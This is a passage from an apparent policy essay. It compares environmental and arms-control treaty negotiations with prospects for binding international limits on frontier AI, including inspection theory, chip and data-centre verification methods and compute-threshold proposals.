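UNEP hosted all of these talks, and the formal voting rule hardly changed between mercury and plastics, so producers' interests are the most likely reason for the different results. AI currently resembles plastics more than ozone in this respect, because the leading producer opposes mandatory limits. The mercury case is more encouraging, because a producer's position can change with an election. UNEP had published an assessment of mercury in 2002, so governments already had a forum and a body of evidence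 when American policy changed.

### Hydrofluorocarbons and the choice between two treaties

The case of HFCs is closer to an experiment, because the same governments could have limited the same gases in either of two forums. HFCs do not destroy ozone, so industry adopted them as the Montreal Protocol phased out older chemicals. But they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 counted them towards industrialised countries' emission limits, while the Montreal Protocol was encouraging their use.

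*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) treats this as a leading example of what can go wrong when no institution has authority over the others.

In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius, two island states, proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal later that year. China, India and Brazil objected that HFCs did not harm the ozone layer and belonged to the climate treaty. The objection had some legal basis, since the ozone treaties were meant to protect the ozone layer. It also suited the three countries, because the Kyoto Protocol set no emission limits for developing countries.

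The dispute lasted for years. In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work on HFCs through the Montreal Protocol and leave emissions reporting to the climate treaty. In November 2015 the protocol's parties agreed to negotiate an amendment the following year, and they adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. (Cihon and colleagues incorrectly date it to 2015.) The amendment states that HFCs remain within the scope of the climate treaties. This dealt with the objection by letting both forums keep part of the subject.

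The Kigali Amendment requires industrialised countries to cut their production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036. China and most other developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024 and must cut them by 80% by 2045. India and several other hot countries have slightly more time. The amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States, China and India have ratified it.

The argument over forums therefore contributed to a seven-year delay. If use of a gas grows by 7% a year, it is about 61% higher after seven years, and many of the new machines containing the gas will run for another decade or more. But it would be unfair to blame the whole delay on divided jurisdiction. Replacements for HFCs were improving during those years, and some governments might have refused limits in any forum in 2009.

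The existing treaty made the eventual agreement much easier. Negotiators could reuse its later deadlines for developing countries, its restrictions on trade with non-parties, and its method of adding up different gases, this time weighting them by their effect on the climate. Three expert panels and the protocol's Multilateral Fund were already in place. IISD credits the fund with more than 10,000 projects worth over $4.2 billion since 1991. Building all this for a new treaty on HFCs would have taken years.

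IISD (2025) cites a projection that the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. It also reports that the parties argued in November 2025 over gaps between the HFC emissions that governments report and those that scientists measure in the atmosphere. Parts of the world have no monitoring stations, so even an experienced treaty body can struggle to verify emissions.

The HFC case raises problems for both sides of the argument about AI. Handling ozone and climate separately delayed limits on HFCs, but the Montreal Protocol's narrow subject had helped to create the problem, because its parties judged new chemicals mainly by their effect on ozone. Similarly, if an AI treaty limited only the computing power used in training, developers might put more effort into making models more capable after training.

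The agreement between Obama and Xi was useful partly because a treaty already existed that could include it. If the US and China agreed on a limit in their AI dialogue now, they would have to write a new treaty for it.

### When does fragmentation do harm?

Cihon and colleagues define centralisation as placing a subject under the authority of a single umbrella body, and fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Most subjects fall between the two. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements, and UNEP has no general authority over them. The ozone talks therefore dealt with one problem in a single forum, within a fragmented field. Similarly, governments could negotiate limits on frontier AI in a single forum and discuss other AI issues elsewhere.

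Cihon and colleagues find two main arguments for centralisation. The first is that a central body has more political power over states and other institutions. Fear of breaking WTO rules, for example, has made the negotiators of environmental treaties reluctant to use trade restrictions. The second is that a central body is more efficient, because governments pay for one set of staff and experts and send delegates to one place. These savings matter most to poorer countries. Natorski observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI.

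Cihon and colleagues' first argument against centralisation is that it slows agreement. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and because companies know more than governments do. Both were also true of CFCs, but UNEP's talks on the Montreal Protocol took little more than two years.

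A central institution can also be brittle. Companies or governments that want to capture it know exactly which body to pressure. If it fails publicly, it can discredit later attempts, and if it survives without achieving much, it can make it harder to set up something better. In a fragmented system, every institution would have to fail at once to do the same damage.

Wide membership and strict rules are also hard to combine. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change avoided most legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's consent. The United States later left. The Montreal Protocol achieved both wide membership and strict rules, but it took many years to add members and tighten its limits.

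Both powerful and weaker countries can use *forum shopping*, which means choosing the forum most likely to give the result one wants. Rich countries moved negotiations over intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind. But weaker countries and campaigners can also leave a deadlocked forum, as they did when they negotiated the landmine ban.

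In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it in the G7 the next year, so its supporters took the idea to the OECD, where it became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Changing hosts saved the project, but the partnership began with 15 members, and the UN did not create its own panel until 2025.

Biermann, Pattberg, van Asselt and Zelli (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, offer a way to judge when this kind of division does harm. They look at how closely the institutions are linked, whether their core rules conflict, and whether the major powers support the same ones:

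- *Synergistic* fragmentation has one core institution that all the important countries support, with the others closely tied to it. The ozone treaties are their example.
- *Cooperative* fragmentation has looser links, and some countries stay outside the core institution but keep working with it. The United States did this when it rejected the Kyoto Protocol and remained in the climate convention.
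- *Conflictive* fragmentation has largely separate institutions with conflicting rules, and the major powers support different ones.

They think the conflictive kind generally does more harm than good, while the cooperative kind has both costs and benefits.

### Applying the criteria to AI

The table sets Cihon and colleagues' main criteria against the record of the AI forums.

| Criterion | Expected effect of a single body | AI record by December 2026 |
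|---|---|---|
| Political power | More influence over states and other institutions | No forum can direct another |
| Efficiency and participation | Lower costs, especially for poorer countries | 118 countries had joined none of the seven agreements that the UN's advisers compared in 2024 |
| Speed | Slow to set up | The summits produced company commitments within about six months, all voluntary |
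| Brittleness | One failure can damage the whole effort | The scientific report outlasted the summits' focus on safety |
| Breadth and depth | Hard to combine | REAIM's firmest text had fewer endorsers than its predecessor |
| Forum shopping | A well-designed body can deter it | The United States and China have each founded a group without the other |

Splitting negotiations across several forums has mostly helped with tasks that need speed and experiment, such as assessing risks and drafting voluntary standards. It has helped much less with limiting what countries build, which requires a forum with enough authority to get the leading producers to commit at the same time.

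By Biermann and colleagues' standards, the AI forums are partly cooperative and partly conflictive. Their declarations rarely contradict one another, though this is easier when the texts are vague and non-binding. The forums are loosely linked in science, where the same experts contribute to different reports. The major powers are more divided. China backs the World AI Cooperation Organization and the United States backs Pax Silica, but both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration and still talk to each other directly. The chip controls are the most conflictive part, since one side designed them to hold the other back.

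Cihon and colleagues recommended watching three things before deciding whether to centralise: whether institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. The two gaps they named in international law in 2020 were AI-enabled cyber warfare and high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

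Six years later, the United States and China have a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue whose American name refers to superintelligence. But none of the main AI forums has a mandate to negotiate binding limits on either subject. Governments have recognised the gaps but not filled them, which is a reason to doubt that they will organise themselves in time.

### What evidence would settle the point

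Ozone, mercury, plastics and HFCs are only four cases, and governments did not assign them to forums at random. Governments are more likely to give one host a strong mandate when the leading producers already want an agreement, which makes single hosts look more effective than they are.

A single host can appear to make success more likely even if it has no effect, because producers may be willing more often in the negotiations that have one. Suppose a researcher studies 20 negotiations with a single host and 20 spread over several forums. In both groups, a negotiation has an 80% chance of success if producers are willing and a 20% chance if they are not. If producers are willing in 15 of the single-host negotiations and five of the others, about 13 of the single-host negotiations should succeed, nearly twice the seven or so expected among the others.

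A better study would therefore include failed negotiations and record what the producers wanted before anyone agreed on a mandate. It could then compare talks in which producers were equally willing but some had a single host and others were spread across several forums. If the talks with a single host still led to binding agreements more often, that would be good evidence that a single host helps. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the host from that of the decision rule, since a single forum that works by consensus may be no better than several forums that do not.

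The plastics talks in Nairobi will provide some evidence. If they produced limits on plastic production that American and Saudi opponents eventually accepted, without a change in the costs they faced, UNEP's role would look more important than it does now. A treaty without such limits would fit the explanation that agreement depends on governments' interests.

For AI, the most useful evidence would come from Washington and Beijing. If they turned the Shenzhen understanding into a treaty by themselves, it would show that some limits on military AI do not need an outside host. If they agreed in principle to limit frontier model training but then stalled because no forum could deal with both civilian and military uses, the lack of a host would be a plausible cause. The two governments have not yet agreed on any limit on training, so nobody can tell whether a better forum would help them keep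 one.

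## Have security negotiations produced binding limits?

Defence and arms-control officials have negotiated binding limits on weapons several times since 1945. The table lists the best-known attempts and the number of years from the start of formal talks to the adoption of a text. It makes success look more common than it was, because few people remember talks that failed early.

| Attempt | Forum | Years taken | Decision rule | Leading powers bound? | Verification |
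|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | 6 months to a vote, then deadlock | Majority vote, then a Soviet veto in the Security Council | No agreement | International ownership and inspection (proposed) |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Geneva disarmament committee | About 3 | US-Soviet draft, then a General Assembly vote | Only lightly | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
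| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Geneva disarmament committee | About 2½ | US-Soviet draft, then a General Assembly vote | Yes | None |
| SALT I and Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | US-Soviet talks | 2½ | Both must agree | Yes | Satellites and other national intelligence |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | US-Soviet talks | About 7, with a break | Both must agree | Yes | On-site inspections |
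| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Conference on Disarmament, Geneva | 12 | Consensus | Yes | Declarations and inspections |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW | About 1½ | Consensus | Yes, though the United States joined only in 2009 | None |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Meetings outside the UN, led by Canada | Just under 1 | Two-thirds vote available | No | Reports by the parties |

Five of these eight attempts led to agreements that pass the legal, own-conduct and coverage tests. Security-led forums can therefore produce binding limits, and two of the five agreements came from forums that work by consensus.

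The Baruch Plan failed partly because of its terms. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, but offered to give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place. Hatz reports the view that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. This problem is hard to avoid with AI. Freezing each country's stock of chips would keep the United States ahead. An equal cap on the largest training run would let China catch up, which Americans might find just as unfair.

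The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mainly restrains countries that had no nuclear weapons when it was written. The five recognised nuclear powers promised not to transfer the weapons to others and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but they accepted no numerical limit on their own arsenals.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for everyone, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and kept running a large secret programme, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

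### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but allowed countries to make and store them. The Conference on Disarmament began work on a full ban in 1980. From 1984 its negotiators had a mandate to work out the whole convention "except for its final drafting", a restriction governments later dropped. Delegates revised a rolling text from year to year, as the experts on autonomous weapons do now.

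Inspections were the hardest subject. In 1984 the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any site at short notice, and the Soviet Union refused. When the Soviet government accepted mandatory inspections in 1987, American officials had to think harder about what foreign inspectors might see in their own laboratories and weapons plants. Chemical companies similarly worried about trade secrets.

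The negotiators settled on *managed access*, which means a country must let inspectors in but may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. Governments tried out inspections at real chemical plants during the talks, so they had some idea of what the rules would mean in practice.

The end of the Cold War also helped. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up the American demand to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined. In 1992 the German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, wrote compromise wording for the points still in dispute, much as Tolba had done for ozone. The Conference adopted the text by consensus that September.

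The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of this stock in July 2023. Like the Montreal Protocol, the convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been less successful against hidden weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later found that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none has done so.

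The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for supporters of security-led talks on AI, since it bans a weapon whose ingredients have thousands of civilian uses. But the superpowers had nuclear weapons and could do without chemical ones. Negotiating the convention also took twelve years, and much of the progress came after relations between the superpowers improved.

### Blinding lasers

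Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of lasers that blind soldiers in 1986, and the Red Cross then convened experts to study the injuries. By 1995 the weapons were close to use. The US Army was developing a laser to fit on a rifle, and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. The United States opposed a ban until September of that year, when the Pentagon changed its policy. The following month in Vienna, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus on a protocol banning the use of blinding lasers.

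The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not forbid making or owning them. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if the beam accidentally blinds someone. The protocol has no verification system, but no large-scale use of blinding lasers has been confirmed since.

The forum that agreed to ban blinding lasers is now discussing autonomous weapons, so its consensus rule does not make a ban impossible. But militaries gave up little by accepting the laser ban, because few commanders thought they needed to blind enemy soldiers permanently, and they kept every other military use of lasers. Autonomous drones are already in combat, and armed forces value them. The laser protocol is a better precedent for limiting something that militaries could do with AI but mostly don't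 want to, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear missiles.

### Landmines

In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of governments that wanted one. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty in December 1997.

Austria wrote the first draft of the mine ban treaty. Only governments that had declared support for a ban could take full part in the final talks, in Oslo. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes there. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a nine-year delay, among other conditions. The other governments refused, and it withdrew. The conference adopted the treaty the next day, and 122 countries signed it in December.

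The parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined, so the treaty fails the coverage test. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, yet it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving, partly because Russia had never joined.

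A landmine does most of its harm where people lay it, so even a partial ban saves many lives. A partial ban on frontier AI would be much less effective.

### American and Russian nuclear limits today

No treaty now limits the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

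The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits temporarily, but that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits. It also notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This may be a real opening. However, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after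 Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, saw few tangible results from Trump's trip to Asia.

People disagree about how useful the lost treaties were. Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that binding, verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the process. Both could be right, since a treaty can limit the number of missiles for years even if its parties are slow to deal with cheating.

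The lapse of the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia is a bad sign for binding limits on AI, because the two countries did not replace it despite more than fifty years' experience of counting each other's missiles.

### Why inspections are so hard to agree on

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think that mistrust, which people often blame when arms control fails, is only part of the explanation. A government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so Coe and Vaynman ask why governments refuse even when they have nothing to hide.

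Their model has two countries, one that might arm and one that monitors it. Each round works like this:

1. The monitoring country either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as attacking or building more weapons of its own.
2. The other country decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer.
3. If it accepts, it chooses whether to arm in secret. This costs money and may not succeed in that round.
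4. The monitoring country may detect the attempt. Inspections make this more likely.

An agreement must first meet a *transparency requirement*, which means that detection is likely enough to make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out the model's discount for future benefits, the country that might arm will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. G is how much better it is to become armed than to be caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

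Suppose arming costs a country 1 and has a 20% chance of bringing a gain of 65. The expected gain from trying is then 0.2 × 65 − 1 = 12. The country also gets a reward worth 20 for complying, which it loses if the attempt is detected or if it succeeds, since everyone then knows. With a 50% chance of detection, the chance of losing the reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the country gains nothing by cheating. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is only 8.8, and the country will cheat.

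The second condition, the *security requirement*, is that inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring country would do better by using the information than by keeping the agreement. Inspectors looking for one weapon may learn where others are, or how to attack the base they are visiting.

Suppose inspections must catch at least 50% of cheating to deter it, but inspections that catch more than 40% reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. No level of inspection meets both conditions, so there is no deal. If better procedures raise the safe limit to 60%, any level between 50% and 60% would work.

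Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle to inspections is therefore the information they reveal, and better inspections may make this problem worse.

### The evidence from Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The most disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

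Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused such inspections, partly because it did not want France to discover how few military supplies Britain had.

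The INF Treaty shows how governments can agree on inspections. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and agreed to inspections.

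These cases, from very different periods, are persuasive evidence of what officials worried about but less conclusive about causes. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West, so his government may have judged inspections safe because it already wanted a treaty. Coe and Vaynman also chose only a few cases, though the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

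They did not study AI, but their theory applies differently to different limits on it. A limit on what military software may do is like the failed limit on air forces, because inspectors would have to look inside systems that armed forces keep secret. A limit on very large training runs is closer to the limit on battleships, because the data centres are huge and take months to build. However, outsiders can see a data centre much more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing.

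### Technologies that are everywhere

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies more systematically, by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they learn more about things the agreement does not cover.

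Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, which gave them 29 cases to sort:

| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. Agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | 6 cases, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements often possible with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons. A "dead zone" for agreements |

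Inspections are easier for governments to accept when a technology is used narrowly, as nuclear technology is. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But they would learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, became harder to limit. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell what most Soviet ones were for. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and both countries' armed forces depended on space. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. In one round the Soviet side wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way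 to prove that it was harmless.

Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biotechnology has a treaty, the unverified Biological Weapons Convention. This fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe knew how each had turned out when they classified it. They also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman, who credit better satellites with making it possible to limit missiles. Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets themselves had changed, because the Soviet Union had begun to put its missiles in silos while space rockets still used large, open launch sites.

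Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". They make this prediction in their conclusion, and AI is not one of their 29 cases. They reason that military and civilian systems look alike unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and that governments will not allow such inspections because AI will be part of so much else. They suggest limiting behaviour instead, since other countries can observe an attack even if they cannot inspect the system behind it. But those countries can respond only after the damage is done.

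Their argument is strongest for an agreement that restricts military AI but not civilian AI. A cap on all large training runs would not require inspectors to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when governments could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries. A cap on AI training would have the same weakness, because it would limit medical research and business software along with weapons.

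### Checking chips and data centres

Researchers have responded to this pessimism by proposing ways to monitor computing power without inspecting anyone's models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually combine these to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but acknowledge that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

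Shavit (2023) proposed one of the more detailed schemes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched. They would also track chips from the factory so that a developer could not use secret ones. Ideally, inspectors would learn the run's size and whether it followed the rules, but not how to copy the model. The sensor for the INF Treaty was based on the same idea.

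| Method | Current state |
|---|---|
| Finding large data centres in satellite images | Researchers already do this |
| Software that estimates where a chip is | Nvidia has built an optional version, which an owner can leave switched off |
| Chips that prove which program they are running | On sale as a security feature, but unproven against a government that owns the chip |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Works in experiments on small language models |
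| Accounting for every advanced chip in a country | Proposed |
| Locks that let other governments stop a data centre | Proposed |

No rival governments have demonstrated any of these methods on each other's frontier data centres. Secret chips are probably the most serious gap, because even a perfect monitor in one building cannot detect banned training in another. Satellite images and electricity records would help with a few large sites, but would be much less useful against thousands of chips spread over many small sites.

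### Draft agreements on frontier AI

How difficult a limit is in practice depends heavily on where it starts. Most proposals set a threshold for *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compare several in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The last column below assumes Nvidia H200 chips running at 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers.

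| Proposal | Threshold, in calculations | Chips needed to reach it in about 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |

A single chip in a basement could reach the lowest threshold in about two weeks, so enforcing it would mean monitoring almost everyone who owned such a chip. The highest threshold would mainly affect large data centres, but it would allow much more capable models. Any threshold would also have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Miotti and Wasil propose a threshold that governments would review at least once a year, while other researchers suggest reviews every couple of months. Even the Montreal Protocol's fast procedure for tightening limits would be too slow for such frequent reviews.

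Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, crossing a threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, not an automatic ban. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal depends on tests that can identify such risks, but Britain's institute has warned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

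A cap would also need rules for ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) found that earlier treaties mostly explain how a country can leave, not how the parties will know that the danger has passed. A 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which Finke discusses, sets conditions for ending its limits, including an expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring.

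Finke proposes that China and the NATO countries sign an agreement capping training compute. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
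| NPT | 25 years, then made unlimited | 3 months | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2019 |
| New START | 10 years, plus one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 90 days | None |
| Finke's proposed cap | 5 years | 4 months | Not in force |

Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a leading country that already had the data centres could prepare a much larger training run during the notice period and start it the day the period ended.

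The five-year limit is similarly weak because a government that expected to win an unrestricted race could let the cap expire by refusing every proposed condition and extension. The Montreal Protocol's final cut avoided this problem because it took effect by default. An AI cap that continued unless most parties voted to relax it would be harder to wait out, but governments would be less willing to sign it.

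All these plans come from researchers and campaigners. None is on the agenda of any of the main AI forums.

### What would count as progress

Another summit declaration or a longer list of endorsers would say little about whether governments will accept binding limits. The following steps would be better evidence:

- **An agreed text from Washington and Beijing.** A published version of the Shenzhen understanding would be a start, and a treaty would be better.
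- **A protocol on autonomous weapons.** The CCW's experts could recommend a binding one without an American or Russian objection.
- **A mandate to limit training.** The US-China dialogue, or any other forum that includes both countries, could receive an order to draft limits on frontier AI by a certain date, for civilian and military projects alike.
- **Compulsory rules at home.** The American and Chinese governments could require developers to report and license very large training runs. They cannot reliably promise limits abroad that they have no power to enforce at home.
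- **An exchange of figures.** They could tell each other how many advanced chips their largest data centres contain, and let the other side compare the numbers with its own intelligence.
- **A joint test of monitoring.** Each country could let the other's technicians try out a monitoring device at one data centre.

A joint test has a good precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. Two years later, the two countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had signed in 1974. A similar experiment with AI chips would show whether a verification method that works in a laboratory can also satisfy a rival government. It would not commit either government to a limit, and it could take place at a data centre with no valuable models in it.
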